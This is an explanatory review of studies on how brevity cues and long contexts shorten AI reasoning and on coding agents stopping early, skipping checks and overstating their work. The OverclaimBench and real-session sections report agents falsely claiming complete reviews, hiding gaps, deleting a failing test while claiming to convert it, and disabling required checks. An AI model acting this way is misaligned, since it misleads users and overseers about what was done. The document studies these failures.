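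## Do instructions and surroundings that invite brevity have the same effect?

Developers can make a model briefer without retraining it by asking for short answers in the prompt. Text already in the context window can also shorten a model's reasoning, even when nobody has asked for brevity. Because the weights stay the same, researchers can compare the same model with and without these cues. The cues often reduce length with little loss, but they do harm when they lead the model to leave out something the task depends on.

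### A word limit in Claude Code

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The limit allowed 25 words of text between tool calls and 100 words in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the new Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, which made it better at hard problems but also made it use more tokens.

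The limit had passed several weeks of internal tests. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

The limit covered only visible text, so it's not obvious why it would affect the code. Perhaps the agent uses its messages as notes. In the example of the 60 files, a remark that some files may take their date format from a settings file could lead to another search twenty steps later. A 25-word limit leaves little room to work out how else a program might write a date, though the model could still do that in its thinking. The model may also have taken the limit as a sign that the user wanted quick work in general, and so run fewer searches and tests.

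Anthropic's account includes no test of either explanation. It doesn't name the evaluation or report how often the agents checked their work, and it attributes the harm to the limit "in combination with other prompt changes". The case is fairly good evidence that a prompt can pass a developer's usual tests and still make an agent worse, but weak evidence about skipped checks.

The users' complaints are even weaker evidence about the word limit, because two unrelated faults had affected Claude Code. From 4 March to 7 April, it ran at a lower default effort. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Both faults ended before the word limit took effect.

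Anthropic also mentions that it used model training, as well as prompting, to reduce verbosity, but it doesn't describe the method.

### Concise answers to short questions

Requests for brevity do little harm when the right answer is short. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) gave eight models 11,465 questions from five tests, including school mathematics, yes-or-no questions about a passage and multiple-choice science. Their mildest system prompt told the models to leave out words such as articles and prepositions, and stricter ones allowed little more than keywords. Accuracy on the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions mostly held up even under the stricter prompts.

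The mildest prompt cut the cost of answers by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on three of the four commercial models. The fourth, GPT-5.4, was cheaper on only two of the five tests because hidden reasoning accounted for most of its cost, and asking for terse text apparently did little to reduce that reasoning.

When Adeyemi and colleagues made questions terser by removing articles and prepositions, three of the four commercial models wrote between 10 and 18 more tokens per answer on average, and accuracy fell. The models didn't simply copy the user's style, and may have been compensating for questions that had become harder to understand.

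Other tests also found little harm on short questions. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking five small models to be concise shortened their answers to school mathematics problems by 11.5% while preserving 99.9% of their accuracy.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that brevity could even help. Limiting large models to short answers, such as 50 words for mathematics, raised their accuracy on 115 problems by 26.3 percentage points, from 40.2%. But Hakim had picked those problems out of 1,485 because small models did better on them than large ones. The large models would have failed some of them by chance, so any different prompt would probably have recovered part of the loss. The experiment doesn't show how the limit would have affected the other 1,370 problems.

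Brevity is riskier when a good answer has to contradict the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions, some of them based on satire and false rumours. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a particular party won the election. A model can name a country in one word, but it needs at least a sentence to explain that no such plan exists. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and reduced their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. Newer models may do better.

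An agent could face the same problem if its instructions contained a mistake. Suppose the user in the date example had said that all 60 files used the same format code. The agent would have to discover that this was wrong and then say so, and a request for brevity might discourage both.

### Asking an agent to work efficiently

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested this kind of request by giving six open models and Claude Sonnet 5 24 small tasks with differently worded prompts. One prompt told the agent to work efficiently, open more files only when the evidence required it, make the smallest sufficient change, run the relevant tests, and stop as soon as the work met the stated criteria.

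On tasks with clear instructions, the efficiency wording did no measurable harm, and the agents diagnosed errors and checked the final result as much as they did with the ordinary prompt. That is reassuring, but the efficiency wording explicitly asked for tests. The ordinary prompt also told the agents to stop when the tests passed, so the experiment compared two prompts that each contained a stopping rule.

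The result was different on a task with an ambiguous description, from a separate set of eight. Claude Sonnet 5 failed hidden tests in three of five runs with the efficiency wording and in none of five with the ordinary prompt. The agent ran the visible tests as instructed, and they passed, but it hadn't opened the project file that explained the requirements, and nobody had told it to search for one. If the wording made no difference, all three failures would still fall among the five efficiency runs about one time in 12, so this result needs repeating on more tasks.

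Prompts can also increase checking. When Weinberger and Hozez demanded absolute certainty, the open models typically made one or two more tool calls after the tests had passed, but didn't solve more tasks. One model reran a passing set of tests six times. A simple request to verify can be more useful. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) found that one added sentence raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.431 to 0.590. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) found average gains of 3.3 and 3.9 percentage points on two coding benchmarks, though some models got worse.

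The rest of the harness also affects how often an agent checks its work. In Weinberger and Hozez's experiment, test runs made up 52% of tool calls under Claude Code and 22% under a simpler harness called PI.DEV. Someone who measures the rate of checking in only one harness could easily mistake it for a fixed trait of the model.

### When a model's own earlier reasoning is terse

A model can become briefer without any instruction to do so. Hristov (2026), in *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?*, tested whether terse reasoning early in a task leads to terse reasoning later. The experiment used six models and 12 planning tasks, such as choosing a rescue plan that meets limits on cost and risk. It worked like this:

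1. A model started a task, reasoned about it and requested some tool calls.
2. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, rewrote that reasoning more tersely before seeing each tool's result. In one example it cut 152 words to 41.
3. The original model continued the task three times from its own reasoning and three times from the rewritten version. The instructions, tool calls and tool results up to that point were identical.

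Later reasoning was shorter after the rewrite in 151 of 172 comparisons, with a median reduction of 32%. The number of successful continuations barely changed, from 165 of 174 to 166. In the two models that Hristov analysed turn by turn, the reduction grew from 9% on the first turn to 56% on the third, so the effect may build up as the model adds terse reasoning of its own.

These results cover only the rewrites that Hristov accepted. Of 72 starting points, 14 dropped out because the model had taken a wrong action or the rewrite had changed or lost something important. The same model wrote and judged the rewrites. The entire net gain in success came from GLM 4.7 Flash, which had only five of its 12 starting points left. Without that model, success fell from 154 to 152 of 159. Hristov also reran four continuations that had hit a length limit or a technical error. Counting the original attempts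 instead still gives shorter reasoning in 149 of 169 comparisons.

In a smaller coding study, Hristov measured checking directly by comparing how much two models reasoned before submitting a program, after each had written one and seen it run on public tests. Among DeepSeek V4 Flash's successful continuations, 11 of 18 (61.1%) included extended checking when the original reasoning was in place, and none did after it was rewritten. The median reasoning before submission fell from 489 tokens to 12.

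This drop is striking, but the way the cases were selected makes it hard to tell whether it matters. Half of the 24 starting points dropped out because the model ran out of room. Hristov decided only afterwards to count 350 or more reasoning tokens as extended checking, and the 61.1% covers only continuations that succeeded. In almost all of those, the model submitted the program unchanged, so there was no error for the check to find. Overall, each version solved 33 of 36. The study is good evidence that the style of a model's earlier reasoning can lead it to drop a check, but it can't show that the model would have kept a check it needed.

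When Hristov had the reasoning paraphrased at about its original length, success fell from 68 of 69 to 59 of 69, even though later reasoning didn't become reliably shorter. The paraphrases may have left out or obscured something the model needed.

Hristov also rewrote reasoning continuously while four models worked on 50 software problems each. The number solved changed by at most three in either direction. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash made 30% fewer tool calls and solved 29 problems instead of 32. One version of Kimi K2.6 wrote less reasoning per response but made 20% more tool calls, and it solved 32 problems instead of 31. Each version ran only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

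### When unrelated text comes first

A model's reasoning can shrink even when the surrounding text has nothing to do with brevity. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same problems alone, paired with a second problem, after an unrelated exchange in a chat, or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. These are the results with and without Shakespeare on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

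| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |

The models that shortened their reasoning most also lost the most accuracy here, but the pattern was weaker on difficult science questions. After an unrelated chat exchange, Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning on those by 74% and lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. When given text from Shakespeare's plays, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66% and lost 20.7 points. Replacing the plays with mathematical proofs made little difference in the two models that Rodionov and colleagues tested, so the subject of the text wasn't the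 cause.

The added text mainly shortened the reasoning that came after the model had found an answer. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner with the added text, but the reasoning after it shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from almost finished reasoning and had the model generate them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of unrelated text came first. The preceding reasoning was the same in both cases, so the added text itself made the model more likely to stop.

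The model was also more confident when the unrelated text came first. Rodionov and colleagues asked it to rate partial solutions that it had written without any added text. It gave the highest rating to 62% of them, and to 90% of the same solutions when the unrelated text was in front. A brevity heuristic may therefore not simply be a low threshold for calling work finished. The threshold could have stayed the same while the model's confidence reached it sooner.

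After the model had finished, Rodionov and colleagues added a line telling it to check everything again, which helped somewhat. With the plays still in the context, Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%. With the plays removed, the same instruction raised it to 71.8%, close to the original 72.7%. The plays therefore made checks less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching only 69.3% even without the plays, so missing checks at the end probably don't explain most of its loss.

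### Is the shortening a learned habit?

Asking a model for concise answers, like changing its effort setting, is a poor test of whether it saves effort when nobody asks. The results with Shakespeare are more relevant, because the models used fewer tokens without being asked to, even where this lowered their accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues broke down the results for two models by problem difficulty, and accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

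The evidence doesn't point clearly to a reward for brevity, though. Rodionov and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different stages of training. The reasoning model already shortened its reasoning by 29% after training on examples, before any reinforcement learning, and the final version shortened it by 22%. A length penalty in reinforcement learning can't have caused an effect that was there beforehand. It's also unclear whether reasoning training is responsible. The ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 wrote 26% more when unrelated text came first, but Qwen3.5-27B wrote 19% less even with its reasoning mode turned off.

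These results may fit a habit of checking carefully only in certain contexts better than a general habit of brevity. If a model learns long, careful checking mostly from examples that contain a single problem, it may check carefully only when the input looks like that, and seem to have a habit of brevity elsewhere. Rodionov and colleagues tested something close to this by training Olmo 3 further on a small set of examples, most of which put unrelated text before the problem. After this training, its reasoning was almost the same length when the problem followed a passage of Shakespeare (2,806 tokens) as when the problem appeared alone (2,869).

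Accuracy still fell by 2.3 points, from 96.1% to 93.8%, which is not much less than the 3.1-point fall before the extra training. For this model, at least, shorter reasoning seems to have been mostly a side effect of the added text and to have caused only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

An instruction restored less length than the extra training did. A prompt demanding maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b write more with and without Shakespeare's plays in front of the problem, but the plays still cut its reasoning by 51%, the same as without the prompt. With the plays in front, the prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and Gemma's by 3.9, and lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 2.2. One sentence can make an agent verify more, as the coding experiments showed, but it may not cancel the effect of everything else in the context.

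Rodionov and colleagues didn't test agents, whose context is mostly relevant to the task. If the effect also occurs in agents, an agent could check less at step 150 than at step 10 without having learned to save effort. Researchers could test this by copying the agent's unfinished work into a fresh session, with a short and accurate summary, and seeing whether the same model runs the checks it had been skipping. The summary couldn't be so terse that it shortened the agent's reasoning too.

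## Do agents stop early and leave work unchecked on long tasks?

Agents often end long tasks well before they run out of time or tool calls, and they often present an incomplete review as complete. Few researchers have counted skipped checks, so there is much less evidence about them. None of the studies identifies a learned brevity habit as the cause of what it found.

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in these studies are Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. Later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, may behave differently.

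### Most long runs end because the agent stops

Zheng and colleagues provide the most detailed records of agents stopping, based on their analysis of runs on two sets of long tasks. AutoLab has 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or developing a model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Seven models tried each task three times in the same harness. FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks with a limit of 20 hours, and nine models tried them. In both sets, an agent can hand in work many times, a program scores each version, and only the best score counts.

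On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, after a median of 32% of the time limit. For a two-hour task, the most common length, that is about 38 minutes. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended early, after a median of 53% of the time limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why runs end, but in nearly all of these early endings the agent had handed in work shortly before the end.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the final messages of the AutoLab agents that stopped. In 86.7% of these messages, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and in 26.4% it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Agents mentioned time in only 3.4% of the messages and checked the clock in only 10% of runs. In about 11% of the stops, the agent didn't really decide to stop. It announced a next step and then ended its turn, wrote a tool call as ordinary text so that nothing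 ran, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

A completion claim isn't necessarily false here. Many of these tasks have no natural end, because a program can often be made a little faster, and an agent with a working result can reasonably call it complete. The models also differed widely in how long they worked:

| Model | Runs the agent ended | Median share of time limit used | Points gained per time limit allowed | Points gained per time limit worked |
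|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |

The last two columns leave out the first 5% of the time limit. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the least relative to the time they were allowed but the most relative to the time they worked. Their gain for the time worked is high partly because they stopped early, and progress tends to be faster early in a task. But from 5% to 20% of the time limit, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini still ranked first and GPT-5.5 third. A customer who pays by the hour might even prefer these two models.

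### Would the agents have gained anything by continuing?

An agent that stops a third of the way through its time loses nothing if it has already done all it can. To find out whether agents could have done more, Zheng and colleagues compared sibling runs, which are runs of the same model on the same task. When one sibling stops and another continues at the same moment, neither the task's difficulty nor the model's general ability can explain the difference. Other differences between the two runs are therefore clues to what triggers stopping.

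The sibling runs that had improved most recently were the most likely to stop. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement lowered the odds of stopping by about 41% on AutoLab and 35% on FrontierSWE. Agents seem to stop after handing in work, rather than because they have run out of ideas. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for how recently each run had submitted something for grading, a recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, but a recent submission did. The last submission before a stop set a new best score only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs' other submissions.

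This finding is partly trivial, because an agent that has already decided to stop will hand in its work first. About a fifth of AutoLab submissions contained wrap-up wording, and agents stopped soon after 31% of those submissions, compared with 5% of the others.

In the main analysis, a run's current score had no detectable effect on stopping. An agent well behind its sibling runs was about as likely to stop as one well ahead. A separate analysis of individual AutoLab submissions found a small effect, with 10 more points raising the chance of stopping soon afterwards by 1.3 percentage points. On FrontierSWE, agents were also 7.2 percentage points more likely to stop just after passing the median final score of other models. This looks a little like satisficing with a modest target, although AutoLab showed no clear effect of this kind.

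To see what the stopped runs might have missed, Zheng and colleagues then compared each run that ended early with sibling runs that were within five points of it at that moment and still working. By the deadline, those sibling runs had gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, both on 100-point scales.

The siblings that continued weren't chosen at random, though. An agent may have continued because it still had an idea to try, while the one that stopped had none. When the matching also accounted for recent progress, the gains on AutoLab were still 4.7 to 8.4 points. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because nobody made the stopped agents continue.

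A third set of tasks, EdgeBench, comes closer to that test because its harness prevents agents from stopping. Zheng and colleagues report that, of the progress models made between hours 2 and 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6. At a steady pace it would have been 60%, so the models had slowed down but were still improving.

Agents' claims that they had little left to gain were somewhat informative but often wrong. A sibling run later overtook 24% of the AutoLab runs whose agents claimed to have reached an optimum or something similar, compared with 46% of the runs with other completion claims.

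### How much is left to gain?

Zheng and colleagues define a run's *headroom* as the gap between its best score and a reference score that other runs have reached on the task. In one AutoLab task, two runs of GLM-5.2 had each gone about 10% of the time limit without improving. The run at 65 points, which had much more headroom, went on to gain another 22.7 points, while the run at 91 gained only 1.0.

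In general, the longer a run had gone without a new best score, the less likely it was to find one in the next step, especially on FrontierSWE. But a long gap didn't make the next improvement smaller. Headroom predicted the size of the improvement. When a run was 10 points behind its siblings, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

Zheng and colleagues built these results into their model of when to stop. In the model, another step is worthwhile if the chance of an improvement times its average size exceeds the value of the resources the step uses. They assume that the chance never rises as a run continues or as the time since its last improvement grows. They also assume that the average size depends on headroom and never falls as headroom grows.

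Suppose a step costs 1 point and an average improvement closes half the headroom. The chance of improving is 20% just after a success and 10% after a long dry spell. These values are invented, and for simplicity they ignore the age of the run:

- With 30 points of headroom, even a stalled run should continue, because 0.1 × 15 = 1.5.
- With 8 points, even a run that has just improved should stop, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. No later step will be worth more, since headroom never grows and the chance of improving is already at its highest.
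- With 15 points, a run that has just improved should continue, because 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5. For a stalled run, the next step is worth only 0.75. But a success would also make the steps after it more promising, so the decision could go either way.

A dry spell can therefore change the decision only when headroom is in a middle range, between 10 and 20 points in this example. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the values from recorded runs, ignoring the dry spell gave the same decision at 80% of steps on AutoLab and 72% on FrontierSWE.

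An agent that stops whenever it has submitted some work ignores headroom, so it gives up the most improvement when headroom is largest. This fits the prediction that agents respond more to surface cues than to the value of further work. But an agent working alone usually can't tell how much headroom it has. The researchers estimated headroom from other models' runs on the same task, which the agent couldn't access. The agent may stop too soon because it lacks this information, even if it has no habit of saving effort.

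### What a restart recovers

Zheng and colleagues also used the recorded runs to estimate how much scores could improve if the unused time went to a fresh run. If an agent quits after 30% of the time limit, for example, the harness could start a new run with the remaining 70% and keep the better result. They simulated this without running any new agents by combining the record of the run that quit with a sibling run's record up to 70% of the time limit, then taking the best score from either.

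Restarting the agent whenever it quit raised the average score by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. GPT-5.5, which stopped earliest, gained 13.4 points on AutoLab. It trailed Claude Opus 4.7 there by 9.2 points in single runs and led by 3.4 with restarts, though a lead that small could be chance.

The restarts that raised scores also used extra agent time, equal to 26% of a time limit per task on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. They also gave the model another try, and the better of two tries usually beats a single try, even if the first was complete. To account for this, Zheng and colleagues compared restarting with splitting the same agent time into two or three shorter runs. Restarting scored about the same as the best split on AutoLab and 9.6 points higher on FrontierSWE.

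When the harness restarted stalled runs as well as those the agent had quit, scores fell by 4.6 points on AutoLab and 11.5 on FrontierSWE, because a restart throws away work in progress. A rule based on headroom instead ended a run once the expected gain from further work fell below a set threshold, and restarted only when the agent quit. Using half a time limit per task on average, it beat the best simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. A version based on the time since the last improvement beat them by only 2.6 and 1.2.

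These results are about stopping and don't show whether an agent tested its work before handing it in, or whether testing would have led it to keep working.

### Stopping with most of the work undone

An agent that stops early on AutoLab may still have a good result, but when a task has many separate parts, it is easier to see what the agent left undone. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, including a logistics company and a documentation team. A small documentation task involves reviewing and publishing 6 to 10 pages, and a large one involves 52 to 105.

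A rule-based program had already completed every task, so all of them were possible. Liu and colleagues measured each task's size by the number of tokens in the program's tool calls and their results. They allowed each agent as many tool calls as the program had made, plus a margin for corrections.

| Task size (tokens) | Average share of goals completed | Failed final answers with under 25% of goals met and over half the tool calls unused | Same outcome as a share of all runs |
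|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64K | 90.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 64K–128K | 80.0% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 128K–256K | 71.0% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| 256K–512K | 57.5% | 31.4% | 18.2% |
| 512K–1M | 46.8% | 54.0% | 36.3% |

The third column covers only runs in which the agent submitted an unsuccessful final answer. Failures were also much more common on large tasks, so the share of all runs that ended this way rose even faster. Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed because the agent ran out of tool calls.

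These stops are unlikely to be accidental. Agents had instructions to compare the user's goal with the results they had seen before finishing, and the harness then prompted them to confirm that they wanted to end the entire task. In one large documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 11 of 81 pages with 172 of its 1,715 tool calls when it submitted a final answer. When prompted to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work. The harness hadn't yet compacted the context, so compaction can't have removed the agent's instructions.

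The instructions allowed an agent to stop before finishing a task if it explained what remained and why it was stopping. That may have made stopping seem more acceptable than in a real job. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how accurately the agents described the unfinished work.

Some models were much more persistent on long tasks than others. In 83% of its measured failures on the largest tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash made little progress and left plenty of tool calls unused, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 completed 73% of its goals on tasks of that size. In one logistics task, it made all 256 bookings over 3,571 attempted tool calls, despite 170 errors.

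Liu and colleagues also provide a rough measure of checking. The simulated business rejected work that broke its rules, and the agent saw the rejection. Agents never submitted the work for another check in 5.4% of these cases on the smallest tasks and 10.1% on the largest. Since they followed up about nine rejections in ten even on the largest tasks, ignoring known errors is probably a small part of why so much work remained unfinished. This measure doesn't cover errors that an agent would have found only by looking for them.

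### The same model in another harness

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model succeeded on 42 tasks (84%), up from 9 (18%) on the same tasks in the study's main harness. Unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8.

The Codex version changed how the agent called its tools, which provider route its requests took and how the harness handled a long record all at once, so it is unclear what made the difference. Someone who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model was unable or unwilling to finish this kind of work.

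The jump from 18% to 84% is also weaker evidence about giving up early than it seems. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86% to 94% of its individual goals on finance tasks, depending on task size, but often failed the requirements for the task as a whole. Codex may mainly have helped it finish nearly complete work. It might not have helped with the documentation task that the model abandoned after 11 of 81 pages.

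### When agents run out of time

Agents have less opportunity to stop early when the time limit is tight. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 difficult tasks, such as repairing a broken program that processes scientific data. Most tasks had a 90-minute limit. A grader scored several parts of each task and combined the scores into a total between 0 and 1. A run passed if its total was at least 0.95, and on average the models passed 6.4% of the tasks.

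Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs by how they ended. The agent ran out of time while still working in 79% of them and stopped voluntarily in only 19%. They suggest that avoiding repeated verification and redundant exploration might help agents more than better reasoning at individual steps.

The voluntary stops include 14 runs that scored at least 0.75. Li and colleagues call these runs "false finishes". Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped one task with a score of 0.92. The researchers conclude that agents overestimate how complete their work is and do too little final checking.

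That conclusion is plausible, but it is inferred from the scores and the timing of the stops, without a count of checks. Most of the marks came from hidden tests with harder inputs than the examples the agent could see, so an agent could have passed every test available to it and still stopped at 0.85. Seven models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. Because so many stopped at nearly the same point, something about the task itself may make the work look finished when it isn't.

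The other 110 voluntary stops came at lower scores. Kimi K2.6's averaged only 0.11, so it had barely begun the task in many of its runs. The scores don't show whether these agents gave up or mistakenly judged the task finished. The difference matters because another check could correct the mistake but wouldn't necessarily get an agent that had given up to continue.

### Claims about files the agent never opened

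Users can deal with unfinished work more easily if the agent admits it is unfinished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents admit this. In its test, OverclaimBench, agents reviewed collections of files. One task was to audit a billing service for security problems, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release.

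The test has five tasks, and 12 models tried them 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks. The files for each task fitted in every model's context window. The prompts asked agents to report how they chose the scope of their review.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the final reports disclosed the gaps. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the agents missed:

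| Review | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed it was complete | 409 | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention the gap | 213 | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, and the agent admitted the gap | 152 | 76.8% |

An agent that falsely claims a complete review is overclaiming. Failing to mention a gap in the review can mislead the user in much the same way, though it isn't an overclaim. Agents did one or the other in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, with rates from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews.

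Agents that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, but agents that admitted a gap missed them at an even higher rate. One reason is that admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to spot, so the rates in the table aren't directly comparable.

Whether the agent had read the evidence made a much bigger difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim of completeness removes a warning that might lead the user to look again, though it doesn't cause the agent to miss the defect. In terms of the checking condition, the claim raises the loss from an error because the error is likely to stay hidden longer.

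More reading didn't solve the reporting problem. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which handle part of a task and report back to the main agent. Agents that had to use them were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

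OverclaimBench measures what agents report and one part of the work behind the report, whether they opened the files. Opening the files is part of doing a review, so an unopened file is more like unfinished work than a skipped check. Skipping a file is sometimes sensible; for example, an agent planning a team's next few weeks may not need to read every item on the team's to-do list. But the missed defects show that agents often skipped something important.

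A habit of writing short messages could explain why some agents didn't mention unfinished work. It can't easily explain why an agent would claim to have done more than it did, because "I reviewed all 40 files" is about as long as "I reviewed 31 of 40 files." A tendency to save effort might explain why the agent left files unopened, but not why it claimed to have reviewed them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, though they didn't test this.

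The rates also shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with the evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Overselling in real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) estimates how often agents oversell their success in actual use. It covers about 8,600 sessions from the public collection SWE-chat and from Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each agent's messages would make its work seem more complete or better tested than the record supported. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that it had converted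 the tests.

Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, for instance because the agent's reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going into live use. In OverclaimBench, 36% of all runs contained an explicit overclaim. The two results are compatible because OverclaimBench also counts less serious cases and uses tasks designed to make a thorough review difficult.

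Under the judging instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent is overselling if it reports that tests pass but its record contains no test run, even if the tests would have passed. An agent that says it didn't run them isn't overselling. The overselling rate therefore measures false or unsupported reports, and an agent could skip every check without raising it.

Zhang's second category comes closer to measuring skipped checks. It covers cases where the agent weakens or avoids a check on its work without permission, for example by leaving out a required review or switching off tests that normally run before it saves its changes. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and almost none of Transluce's. The agent in the date example still wouldn't count, because nothing required it to run a test.

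Some agents that avoided checks wrote about saving effort. One wrote that it was "tempted to skip the full ceremony" of a process the user had explicitly requested, then skipped it because the fix was small. If that was its real reason, the agent had considered whether the process was worthwhile, even if it judged badly. A brevity heuristic would have led it to skip the process without considering this.

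## When is brevity harmless, or better than more checking?

An agent is sometimes right to skip a check because the fix is small. Skipping is likely to do more harm when the check would have provided new information, as testing the date 25 December would. Rereading an edit usually just repeats earlier reasoning, so skipping it is likely to do less harm. Most of the evidence that brevity is harmless comes from cutting repeated reasoning.

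### Rechecks that seldom change the answer

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how four reasoning models check themselves on mathematics problems. The researchers split each solution into steps. GPT-5 picked out the steps in which the model evaluated or revised its own reasoning, then sorted them into *rethinks*, where the model considers another approach, and *rechecks*, where it goes over a result it already has. Together, these steps often made up a third or more of a solution. In Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of them were rechecks.

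About 85% to 95% of the rechecks corrected nothing. Some of those results may still have been wrong, because GPT-5 was told to group rechecks that missed a real error with those that confirmed a correct result. The share also depends on the problems. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks, mostly on older competition problems, GPT-5 judged about 30% necessary.

Long and colleagues then tried to stop unnecessary rechecks while the model was reasoning:

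1. A small classifier reads each new sentence and flags any that starts a recheck. Its accuracy in testing was 97%.
2. A search finds the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection of 10,000.
3. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking.
4. The model continues from there, usually without doing the recheck.

On average, selective stopping shortened the reasoning of three models by 8% to 9% and changed their accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 percentage points. Inserting the sentence at every recheck shortened reasoning by 11% to 13% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 20.3%, which comes from inserting the sentence every time. Selective stopping shortened reasoning by at most 16.8% on any test.

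The rechecks therefore did some good, even though few of them corrected anything. For Qwen3-8B, stopping every recheck cut the tokens written per correct answer from about 14,000 to 12,700. That saving is worthwhile only where a wrong answer does little harm.

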